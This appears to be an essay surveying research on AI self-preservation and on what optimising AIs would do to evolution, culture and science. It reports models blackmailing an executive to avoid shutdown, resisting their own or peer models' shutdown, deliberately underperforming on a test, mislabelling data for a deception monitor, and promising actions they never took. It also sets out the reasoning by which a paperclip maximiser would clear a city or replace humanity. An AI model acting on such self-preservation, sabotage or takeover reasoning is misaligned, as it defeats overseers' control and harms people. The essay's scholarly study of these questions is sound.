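Anthropic's tests for *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) involved more serious misconduct. Researchers gave 16 models harmless business goals and access to a fictional company's emails. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Chin notes that the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options and had not seen such behaviour in real use.

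The researchers also removed the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. Emails said that the replacement would have the same goals and do the job better, so a model that cared only about its assignment had little reason to object. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement, and others reasoned that losing them would harm the company, so the blackmail is weaker evidence of a standing preference for survival than it appears. The researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the situation.

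*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also cites blackmail rates for Claude Opus 4 of 55.1% in runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% in runs where it wrote that it was being tested. The model may have behaved better because it suspected a test. But these beliefs weren't randomly assigned, so whatever led the model to call the situation real may also have made blackmail more likely.

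In May 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reduced the blackmail rate in its test from 65% to 19% by training a model on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. Chin reports that newer Claude models score at or close to zero on the original test. The drop is what we would expect if models had learned self-protection from stories, but training might also weaken a tendency with another origin, so the result doesn't show where the behaviour came from. Chin adds that Anthropic found other kinds of misconduct in tests of agents working independently, which suggests that training against one kind does not prevent the rest.

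In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models for self-preservation bias without asking about their motives. They asked the models whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better on average. Each model judged 1,000 cases twice with the same test scores, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of its proposed replacement. A case counted as self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the current system when playing that system, but replacing it when playing the replacement.

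The self-preservation rate was above 40% for most models, but it ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. The rate did not depend simply on ability. GPT-5.2 scored highest on a test of graduate-level science questions, and its rate was 61.3%. When playing the current system, many models warned that switching would be difficult, but they dismissed the same difficulty when playing the replacement.

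The prompt alone determined which system the model should regard as itself, and the model argued for whichever one that was. The results therefore fit imitation better than an attachment to the model's own survival. Migliarini and colleagues also found that models that reasoned for longer were less biased. One Qwen model had a bias rate of 76.6% in its ordinary version and 33.2% in its reasoning version. If the bias came from working out that survival is useful, we would expect more reasoning to strengthen it.

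### A simulated struggle for food

In the most lifelike test, described in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents in a simulated world, a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Everything the agents did used energy, food replenished it, and an agent that ran out died. The prompt included these rules and a list of available actions, which in most versions included sharing energy, attacking other agents and reproducing, but it contained no instruction to survive.

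In one version with plenty of food, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced so often that their population grew exponentially. This is rare evidence about expansion as well as persistence. But the agents had little else to do, and the prompts strongly encouraged them to act like living things. One prompt listed the agent's age, parent and descendants, and asked it to describe its "thoughts and feelings".

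In another version, two agents started with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models did so in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence to tell the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's remained at 50%.

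Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's change suggests that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. Imitation explains the change at least as well, because the extra sentence gave the model a different role to imitate. The sample also appears small. The results are consistent with six trials per model in each condition, which would mean GPT-4o attacked five times without the sentence and once with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

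Another experiment set survival against a task. Agents had to collect treasure within 20 steps, and in some trials they had to cross poison to reach it. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied in both cases. However, the only warning was that an agent that stepped on poison would "die soon". An agent that expected to die before reaching the treasure had no reason to set out, even if it cared only about the task. A better test would have guaranteed that the agent could collect the treasure before it died.

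Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to get resources and stay alive. Mao likewise thinks current models have learned a pattern from human texts rather than inferring that survival is useful. But in the DeepMind tests, resistance disappeared once the models had finished their work, which a general habit of imitating human fear would not explain.

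### Protecting other systems

Models also protect one another. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz had found models scheming to prevent people from turning off other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying the human instinct to protect loved ones and even strangers, or might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", as Fortune quotes them. The supplement to their later paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, reports the same behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools that programmers use for real work.

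The presence of another AI can also affect how a model responds to its own shutdown. In an experiment with four models (*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*), GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% when the scenario included another AI, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%. If a model had a strong standing preference to continue, we would expect to see it with or without the other AI. The results suggest that the other AI's presence changed how these models interpreted the scenario.

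A similar study by a team led by Thilo Hagendorff at the University of Stuttgart and researchers at Oxford drew wide attention in October 2026. AI agents monitored another AI system and had to turn it off if necessary. They tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a news report based on the German newspaper Bild. Attempts were more common when more agents took part and the shutdown seemed more permanent. One agent compared shutting down the other system to murder if it meant losing data tied to that system's memory or identity.

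*KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre Abschaltung* (2026), an article in the far-right German magazine ZUERST!, reports that the agents had no task that the shutdown would have interrupted, that an explicit ban on interfering made interference less common but didn't stop it, and that the agents interfered less when the shutdown was presented as routine. If this is accurate, neither unfinished work nor unclear instructions can explain all of the behaviour. The effect of presenting shutdown as routine is consistent with imitation, and the researchers think the agents reproduced patterns from their training data.

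Protecting a partner also differs from protecting oneself. An agent might do it because training taught it to avoid harming others and it extends this to software. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that METR documented cases in which agents gave up their own chances of completing a task to benefit their group. This doesn't fit the idea that each agent always puts its own assignment first, though the agents gave up success rather than existence.

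### Separating an agent's fate from its task

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the possible reasons in a single set of tests. They wrote 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own mistakes. In one, an agent at a hospital pharmacy has to report faults in its own dose checks, even though this will get it deactivated. They used a language model to judge the agent's behaviour and fixed rules to check whether it had done what the person needed.

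The 15 models protected themselves in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. In 70% of those cases, or about 18% of all episodes, the person never got the outcome they needed. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, and its Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 64%. Claude Haiku 5.5 was close, at 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had asked the agent to decide, though they accept that it can be reasonable. The overall rates therefore include some behaviour that many users would welcome.

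To find out what the agents were protecting, Zhang and colleagues took 12 scenarios in which every pressure favoured self-preservation and reduced one pressure at a time. When the agent faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which it protected itself and cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it protected itself and cited its task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, it cited its task about half as often and its own fate as often as before. A single motive would not easily produce this pattern, so some resistance seems to depend on the work and some on what will happen to the agent.

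Zhang and colleagues also created pairs of scenarios that differed only in who would bear the consequences:

- Agents deliberately underperformed on a knowledge test in 24% of episodes if a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% if it had no such consequence.
- When agents prepared data to train a system for detecting deception, they mislabelled deceptive examples more often if the system would monitor them (21%) than if it would monitor another agent or a human (7%).
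- An agent asked to uninstall itself protected itself in 10% of episodes, but in 54% if its memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.
- Agents resisted a cost cut in 51% of episodes when it would remove them, and in 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool.

The knowledge test is the clearest conflict between survival and an assigned goal in any of these studies. Agents could not have sought survival as a means to doing well on the test, because doing well would have ended them. Those that underperformed may still have wanted to stay available for other work, or been acting like people who fear for their jobs. But they gave up the immediate task for the sake of their own future, which we would not expect if AI were simply a tool for its user's goals.

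An observer could easily overestimate self-preservation in the clinic and cost-cutting scenarios. In the clinic scenario, agents were much more likely to resist when other people would lose something. In the cost-cutting scenario, they defended a tool even more often than they defended themselves, so a general reluctance to remove something useful may explain much of their resistance.

Agents resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69% of episodes. Their rate of resistance to shutdown was near the middle of the range. Bostrom predicted that agents would seek resources as well as survival, but these agents were keeping what they had rather than acquiring more, so this is weak evidence of a drive to expand.

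The scenarios also have limits. GPT-4.1-mini played the person and simulated the results of the agent's actions in every episode. In the 12 scenarios used to compare pressures, the person said nothing after handing over the decision, whereas a real manager might have repeated the order. Two of the three models whose reasoning was saved called almost every episode a test, and still protected themselves. Telling agents that they were being tested reduced the rate of self-protection only from 68% to 60%, so suspicion of a test probably isn't the main cause of the behaviour.

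### Behaviour and motive

Mao's paper offers an exact definition of having no standing preference to continue. Take two situations, *s* and *s′*, that are identical except that the agent is running in *s* and not in *s′*. Let *U* be how much the agent values a situation, and *G* how well that situation achieves its goal. The agent is indifferent to its own existence if

*U*(*s*) − *U*(*s′*) = *G*(*s*) − *G*(*s′*).

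The right-hand side is the value of survival as a means to the task. If staying on would improve the result by 0.1 but the agent acts as if it were worth 0.3, the extra 0.2 is a preference for existing. Language models have no explicit *U* to inspect, so experimenters have to estimate it from how models behave when their survival matters more or less to the task.

Training could teach a model to act calmly about its own end while it keeps a hidden preference to go on, a possibility that Mao takes seriously. A low score such as Gemini 4 Argon's could therefore mean that a model has no such preference or that it doesn't act on it in tests. Zhang and colleagues found that agents were not significantly more likely to block the required outcome when nobody would review their actions. This is some evidence that models don't generally hide a tendency to block such outcomes when they expect scrutiny,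 but it can't rule out that a particular model does.

What agents write is also an unreliable guide. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, words and actions matched in only 43% of self-preservation cases. In 35%, the agent promised to do what the person needed but never did it. An agent's stated reasons are more believable when they predict which changes to the situation will affect its behaviour, as they did for threats to the agent and to its work. Even then, a consistent pattern shows what an agent responds to, but not whether it feels anything or has copied the response from people.

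The tests support Omohundro and Bostrom's view best where unfinished work was at stake, but that view doesn't easily explain why agents defend other systems or deliberately fail a test to avoid replacement. Heylighen's idea that AI systems acquire preferences from human texts can explain both, though such preferences can evidently conflict with what users want. In Boudry's terms, most of this behaviour looks more like the pursuit of targets that depend on context than like an animal's non-negotiable drives. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the most capable models tested, were among those that protected themselves least, which we would not expect if a drive to persist came with intelligence itself, unless training had suppressed it. Selection could act on the large differences between models, but none of these experiments followed a tendency from one generation of models to the next.

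People who run agents can respond to these patterns without knowing what causes them. Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting an agent instead of deleting it when it acts to avoid its own removal, and giving it clear priorities and a working backup when it acts to protect its task. These measures won't work for every model. Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked the required outcome 39 percentage points less often when the researchers made the threat less severe, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate barely changed, whichever pressure they reduced.

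## What a narrow optimiser would do to open-ended processes

A machine with no attachment to its own existence can still destroy other things. The paperclip maximiser would melt itself down for wire if that led to more paperclips, and it would sacrifice a rainforest, a language or a physics department for the same reason. Even without hostility, a powerful brute optimiser might end open-ended processes such as evolution, culture and science, which keep producing things that are both new and learnable.

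### Why an optimiser might end other processes

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) imagines people as the optimisers. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, but humans have used the intelligence it gave them to pursue other things, such as creativity, justice and spiritual experience. If a society ruthlessly organised itself to maximise reproduction, these "would be optimized away as inefficient", because time spent writing a poem, for example, could be spent raising children.

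A paperclip maximiser would value anything, including a new species or theorem, only for its effect on the number of paperclips. Forests and universities use land, metal and energy that the machine could use itself, and as Bostrom argued, resources are useful for almost any goal.

Open-ended processes also threaten a narrow optimiser's goal. Sheth and colleagues point out that anything that keeps producing novelty is unpredictable, and they are concerned about the risk to people. For example, an AI system that keeps making scientific discoveries might one day produce the recipe for a dangerous virus. A paperclip maximiser would have the same problem with human science, since somebody might discover how to switch it off or build a rival with a different goal.

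Because open-ended processes are learnable as well as novel, the machine could take a milder course, monitoring laboratories and intervening only when one came close to a dangerous discovery. But monitoring takes resources too, and missing one discovery might be disastrous.

These considerations fit into a single comparison, with everything measured in paperclips. The machine will leave a process alone only if

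*V* + *C* > *R* + *pL*.

Here *V* is what the process contributes to paperclip production, *C* is what the machine would use up in ending the process, *R* is what the machine could make from the process's resources, and *p* is the chance that the process causes a loss of *L*. Suppose a city's engineers would contribute ideas worth 2 billion paperclips, and clearing the city would use up 1 billion. Its materials would make 10 billion, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its inhabitants will cause the loss of a trillion. The calculation does not include the city's value to its inhabitants. The left side is 3 billion and the right side is 11 billion, so the machine clears the city.

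### What the conclusion depends on

The conclusion holds only if the machine has great power, an unbounded goal and no concern for other processes. If the machine lacks great power, *C* is large because people can defend themselves, sue its owner or turn it off. A paperclip maximiser would then do better to buy its steel and obey the law, but only while it remains weak.

A bounded goal greatly reduces *R*. A million paperclips weigh roughly a tonne, so a machine built to make exactly a million would have almost no use for the rest of Earth's metal. But if it tried to maximise the probability of reaching a million, it could always recount the paperclips, guard them more closely or remove anyone who might take one. The threat from other processes could then outweigh everything else. To make the goal safe, its designers would also have to limit the pursuit of certainty, for example by having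 the machine stop once it estimated a 99% chance of success or at the end of the day.

If the machine gave other processes even a little weight, the result might be very different. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that could capture all of it would lose very little by leaving the Earth its share. If it valued life on Earth at a billionth of what it could make with the Sun's entire output, it would leave us our sunlight, though it would need further reasons to spare the planet's metal and tolerate the risk from its inhabitants. A machine that gave life no weight would have no reason to leave the Earth even that small share of light.

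If designers told a narrow optimiser to maximise novelty, it might replace human culture with its own inventions, or fill the world with ever-changing noise that nobody could learn from. To protect existing open-ended processes, the designers would have to make it value those processes in particular.

### Search without a goal

An optimiser that doesn't value novelty for its own sake might still need it as a tool. Computer scientists call a problem deceptive if the steps that seem to lead towards the goal reach a dead end. A simple example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around a person's fingers when they pull, so they have to push their fingers further in to get free.

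Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested an extreme way of dealing with deception, which is to ignore the goal. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In one version, networks reproduced if their robots finished close to the exit. In the other, called novelty search, networks reproduced if their robots finished somewhere new. The score for novelty was

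*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, *μᵢ*),

where *x* is the place where the robot stopped and *μ*₁ to *μₖ* are the *k* nearest places where other robots, including some from earlier generations, had stopped. The measure of distance was the squared length of a straight line. With *k* = 3, a robot that stopped 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours would score about 4.7, while one that stopped 10, 11 and 12 units away would score about 122. As a check, Lehman and Stanley also chose parents at random.

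| Maze | Search for novelty | Search for the exit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, dead ends brought the robot close to the exit, so when progress was rewarded, the networks that steered into them took over the population. Rewarding progress worked no better than choosing parents at random. Novelty search didn't get stuck, because it stopped rewarding robots for finishing in a dead end once many had done so. In the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed only about a third as many attempts.

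Later experiments produced the same pattern. In the very hard maze of *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search succeeded in 85 of 100 runs, while search for the exit succeeded in none. Search for the exit also failed in all 50 runs on each of the two harder mazes in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022).

Novelty search had no statistically significant advantage over searching for the exit in the open maze. With two walls missing, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering off in slightly different directions, which taught them little about mazes. Novelty search works best when there are few ways to do something new without also learning something useful. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise concludes that novelty alone does no better than a goal when a task has a very large range of situations and actions.

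### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A more recent system keeps the goal but explores widely in pursuing it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one programming agent and let it rewrite its own code, though the underlying language model stayed the same. In each of 80 rounds, the system selected agents from an archive, and each produced a modified copy of itself. The system then tested the new agents' programming ability and added any that could still edit code to the archive, even if they scored worse than their parents.

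The system selected parents according to the weight

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *α* is the share of test problems an agent solved and *n* is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solved 50% of the problems and already had four offspring would have a weight of 0.10. One that solved 30% and had none would have a weight of 0.12, so the system would be slightly more likely to select the worse agent.

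Zhang and colleagues compared this system with simpler versions on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| The original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
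| Archive, but the original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Without the archive, one bad change made later improvements harder, and the system made almost no progress. The archive let the system continue from agents that at first looked like failures. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in performance. But the full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 without the archive.

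The advantage of keeping an archive may be smaller with newer models. Yang, Kong and Jo (2026), in *SelfSearch*, also compared searching an archive with always revising the latest agent. The archive did better in only one of four comparisons, although the gaps were one to five test problems. Each search also had only ten revisions, which gave early failures less time to become useful. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) reports substantial improvement from a single line of agents with no archive.

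### How much exploration an optimiser needs

Novelty also mattered less than expected when language models searched for better solutions. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 15 models repeatedly improve answers to eight problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The novelty of a model's suggestions did not predict its final result. The best models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on the most promising solutions. Novelty helped only when the search stayed close to solutions that already worked well.

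This is consistent with the maze experiments. Random mutation isn't guided towards good solutions, so a reward for novelty keeps the search from stalling. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and can often start in the right area. It needs less exploration of its own because people have already done so much.

People still explore in another way when they decide how to pose a problem. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that simple methods, such as asking a model for many programs and keeping the best, often matched much more elaborate ones. Changing the problem made a bigger difference. On one mathematical problem, where lower is better, every method improved the previous result from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem to let the programs search a larger class of functions, every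 method reached 0.3482. Gideoni and colleagues say that current systems have "a confined form of open-endedness", because people set the boundaries of the search.

The same was true of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which could change neither its tests nor its rule for selecting parents. Its designers suggest letting the tasks evolve too, "as in true open-ended processes". According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system, Hyperagents, can already edit its own procedure for making changes. If machines can do more of this work themselves, an optimiser will depend less on people.

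### The optimiser's exploration and everyone else's

The experiments support the claim that an optimiser facing a hard problem should explore, but they give it no reason to leave anyone else's exploration alone. Even in novelty search, Lehman and Stanley checked whether each robot had reached the exit and ended the run when one had. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its less successful agents because their descendants might score higher. If a paperclip maximiser kept an archive of strange ideas, it would do so because some might lead to more paperclips.

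Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that want to develop a particular technology. In one, researchers follow many different interests and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell one another. The second society would probably progress much more slowly, although the first might also invent terrible weapons. This gives an optimiser a good reason to let its researchers follow their curiosity, though those researchers could be its own programs.

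Human science would also have to be worth the resources it uses. Suppose human scientists make one discovery a year that is useful for making paperclips, and the machine's own programs could make ten with the same energy. The human discovery would then have to be worth more than those ten combined, even before counting the risk that people would discover something dangerous to the machine.

A paperclip maximiser's best reason to preserve independent minds, such as people, is that they might notice things its own programs miss. A thousand copies of one program may share the same blind spots, and nobody can know in advance which odd line of research will turn out to matter. But the maximiser would need only enough independent minds to correct its blind spots, and only until it had a more efficient way to do so. It could record a rainforest's genes before clearing the forest, and it might have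 no use for music.

### Minds to guard the paperclips

There is a more hopeful argument that a paperclip maximiser would spread intelligence through the universe. A sensible machine would know that it could not foresee every danger to its paperclips, whether from nature or from rivals. Paperclips can't respond to danger, so the machine would also have to build minds that could understand and deal with new threats.

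A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so a mind on Earth could not direct the defence of paperclips there. Each region would need its own intelligence. These minds would receive different information and face different conditions, and those that adapted to their surroundings would do better. On this view, the result would be a universe full of diverse individuals, much like the future the inventor Ray Kurzweil hopes for, in which intelligence transforms "dumb" matter.

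The first part of this argument is convincing. Unless the machine knew that nothing could threaten its paperclips, it would want some capable minds wherever the paperclips were. These minds might even do open-ended science, at least until they understood their surroundings well enough that more research would not help.

Any minds that a paperclip-maximising machine built would exist to make and protect paperclips. Matter used to build a mind would be unavailable for paperclips, so the machine would build only as many minds as it needed. It would have no reason to care whether they enjoyed their lives. They might be conscious and happy, constantly anxious about attack, or not conscious at all, depending on what made the best guards. The need for guards would not give the machine a reason to keep existing minds either, because it could replace humanity with minds designed for the job.

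Defenders of the argument compare the machine to evolution, which "aimed" at something most of us don't value and still produced us. They add, fairly, that minds can share a final goal without being identical, just as identical twins with the same values are different people. But the comparison with evolution leaves out how little control evolution has over what people want. It has no foresight, so it could not anticipate contraception or step in to stop people from using it. Ecoffet and colleagues think nearly everything of moral worth comes from people's ability to pursue more than survival and reproduction. A paperclip maximiser would consider a guard faulty if it lost interest in paperclips and took up painting, and would try to prevent such faults before sending any guards out.

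Over thousands of years and great distances, some of the optimiser's guards could drift away from their original goal and start something new. Open-ended culture could then begin again, but only because the optimiser had lost control, and the cultures and species it had already destroyed would not return.

### Similar answers from language models

No existing AI could turn the Earth into paperclips, but some researchers worry that language models are already making culture more uniform. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests with no single right answer, such as those for stories, slogans or ideas. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each from every model.

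Researchers compared the answers using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were. Two identical texts score 1. Answers to different requests usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

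Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Two metaphors, one describing time as a river and the other as a thief, share a topic, a length and a style. Pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some of the effect therefore remains, but it is smaller than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests. Jiang and colleagues describe that comparison as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline.

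The river metaphor did dominate, appearing in 80.5% of the 750 answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of answers from 43 of the original models. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and the remaining answers contained many different images. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers became much more varied by the numerical measures, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

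Neither study includes human answers to the same requests, so neither can show that models are less varied than people. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models may be repeating a very common human choice. The results do support the worry about blind spots, because an optimiser that relied on many language models might get much less variety than one would expect from so many.

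Similar answers from different models are weak evidence about what a narrow optimiser would do to other processes. A model that keeps writing about rivers isn't trying to make everyone else do the same, and it doesn't take away their means of writing something else. Similarity at one time also doesn't rule out novelty over time, since next year's models might all use a new metaphor.

Models could still narrow culture if people used model answers in place of their own ideas. Suppose 30% of people would compare time to a river if they wrote for themselves, and half of all people start copying a model that makes the comparison 80% of the time. The metaphor's share would rise to 55%. Other metaphors would become rarer but would survive, and people could go back to writing their own.

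Some of this replacement may already be happening. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers online, but did not use the answers as a baseline because they suspected language models had written most of them.

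## What an AI with a life-like drive would do to open-ended processes

A paperclip maximiser would keep other minds only while they helped it make or guard paperclips. An AI that strove to persist and expand as living things do would have no product to put first. Life has had this drive for more than three billion years and has produced new species throughout. Some people therefore hope that an AI with a similar drive would continue life's development, even if it replaced humanity.

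### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks people should try to create a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) describes a symposium that Faggella held on the idea in New York in September 2025. He suggested there that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and experience bliss that we can't imagine.

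He also wants the abilities of living things, from claws and eyesight to abstract thought, to keep growing. He calls these abilities potentia, after Spinoza's word for power. On his podcast, The Trajectory, he asks researchers and philosophers what kind of intelligence should shape the future after us.

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach was a guest on The Trajectory's *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, he had already explained what he means by a long game. A cancer plays a short game, because it destroys the body it lives in and usually dies with it. Bach would like to build agents that play the longest possible games, which means keeping "entropy at bay as long as possible, by doing interesting stuff". On this account, the struggle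 against decay is what has to continue, and it could continue without humans.

Richard Ngo, who had questioned Drexler's idea of AI as a set of services, appeared in The Trajectory's *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*. A state space is the set of all conditions a system could be in, so the title suggests a variety of good futures rather than one ideal successor. Ngo left OpenAI to study coalitions, virtue ethics and the foundations of cooperation, according to The Metagame's *The Case For Virtue Ethics In The Age of AGI*. Anyone who judged a successor by those interests would ask how its members treated one another, as well as how capable or conscious they were.

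David Dalrymple (known as Davidad), who used to lead a British government programme on mathematically verifiable AI, told Faggella that a successor needs wisdom above all. He defines wisdom as a grasp of what ought to be the case, just as knowledge is a grasp of what is. He thinks spreading intelligence and power across the cosmos matters only to the extent that wisdom spreads too.

One of these aims can be achieved without the others. Machines could grow more capable without being conscious. A single blissful mind could keep consciousness going for a billion years without discovering anything, which would satisfy part of Faggella's wish but would not be open-ended. A coalition of AI systems could cooperate well with one another while removing everyone else from the planet.

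The complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman doubts that today's AI could continue life's development. He told Faggella that living things build themselves out of matter, whereas computers only move symbols around. He thinks evolution creates possibilities that nobody could have listed in advance, and that no machine has yet done this. This test is stricter than the one Hughes and colleagues use, which AlphaGo could meet within the game of Go. Kauffman thinks that robots able to build themselves may deserve more caution than present AI.

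### A drive without variety

Suppose a single AI had a strong drive to persist and grow. Human science would threaten it as much as it would threaten a paperclip maximiser. The AI could suppress that science and still expand for a million years by adding one identical data centre after another. If it made copies of itself, it would have a reason to correct every copying error, since an altered copy might become a rival.

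No organism can control what its descendants become. A parent's offspring differ from it and from one another, end up in different surroundings, and have their own offspring after the parent is dead. Much of what makes evolution open-ended comes from this lack of control. An AI could have life's drive to persist and expand and still control its descendants.

A large population of AI systems that varied, competed and passed on their differences would be much more likely to keep producing new things. Such a population would also be the ecosystem scenario that Müller and colleagues warn about. Szathmáry, one of those colleagues, told Faggella that the real danger of advanced AI is its ability to evolve, rather than superintelligence or consciousness. This complicates Faggella's hope, because the AI best able to continue life's development might also be the hardest for people to control.

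### Expansion in the history of life

Organisms have transformed the planet before. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere. Cyanobacteria released it as waste when they used sunlight to split water. Oxygen poisons many microbes that live without it, so they probably disappeared from much of the Earth's surface and survived in places such as deep mud. The oxygen also reacted with methane, which had helped keep the planet warm, and this may have contributed to a severe ice age. Microbes leave few fossils, so nobody knows how many kinds died out.

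The same pollution made later life possible. A cell gets roughly fifteen times as much usable energy from sugar by burning it with oxygen as by fermenting it. Large, active animals depend on that energy, but they did not appear until well over a billion years later.

Ordinary competition can also eliminate a species. In the 1930s, the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, on the same bacteria. Each did well alone, but when he put them together, one always died out. He then paired the loser with a third species that fed mainly at the bottom of the tube, and both survived.

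A standard model of competition shows when this happens. Let *K*₁ be the number of individuals of species 1 that the environment can support, *K*₂ the same for species 2, and *α* how much of species 1's room each individual of species 2 takes up. Once species 2 has filled the environment, species 1 can recover from low numbers only if

*αK*₂ < *K*₁.

Suppose an environment has room for 1,000 members of species 1, and each newcomer takes up a tenth of one place. If the environment supports 5,000 newcomers, they take up 500 places and species 1 survives. If it supports 20,000, they would take up 2,000 places, and species 1 dies out even if the newcomers never attack or notice it. AI systems and people need mostly different things, but both use land and energy, and a small overlap could become serious if there were enough AI systems.

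Humans are the closest precedent for an intelligent newcomer. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and many other large mammals disappeared between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, and North America lost roughly 70% of its large-mammal genera. Researchers still dispute how much hunting and climate change each contributed, but in Australia and the Americas the losses broadly followed human arrival.

Hunters could have caused such losses without intending to. Suppose a population of 100,000 mammoths would grow by 2% a year without hunting, but hunters kill 3% a year. The population then shrinks by about 1% a year, too slowly for any generation of hunters to notice much change, and only 1,000 animals remain after about 460 years.

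### Rivals and evolution as a whole

None of these events ended evolution. Cyanobacteria harmed many of the microbes around them but eventually made the living world more varied. After an asteroid killed off most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, mammals diversified into whales, bats and primates. A lineage or a disaster can therefore do great harm to other life without making evolution as a whole less open-ended.

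This partly supports Faggella and partly counts against him. If a successor replaced us and kept inventing things for a billion years, an observer able to learn from its inventions would have to call the process open-ended, but could also truthfully report that human science, music and languages had ended. Recovery can also come too late to comfort those affected. Mammals took millions of years to diversify after the dinosaurs died out.

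The past may also be a poor guide to what a powerful AI would do. Every species so far has been good at some ways of living and bad at others, which left room for other species. Cyanobacteria, for example, could not follow their rivals into the mud. Humans partly broke this pattern by using clothes, fire and boats to spread across the world without waiting for their bodies to adapt. An AI that could redesign its own machinery might go further and occupy almost every refuge itself.

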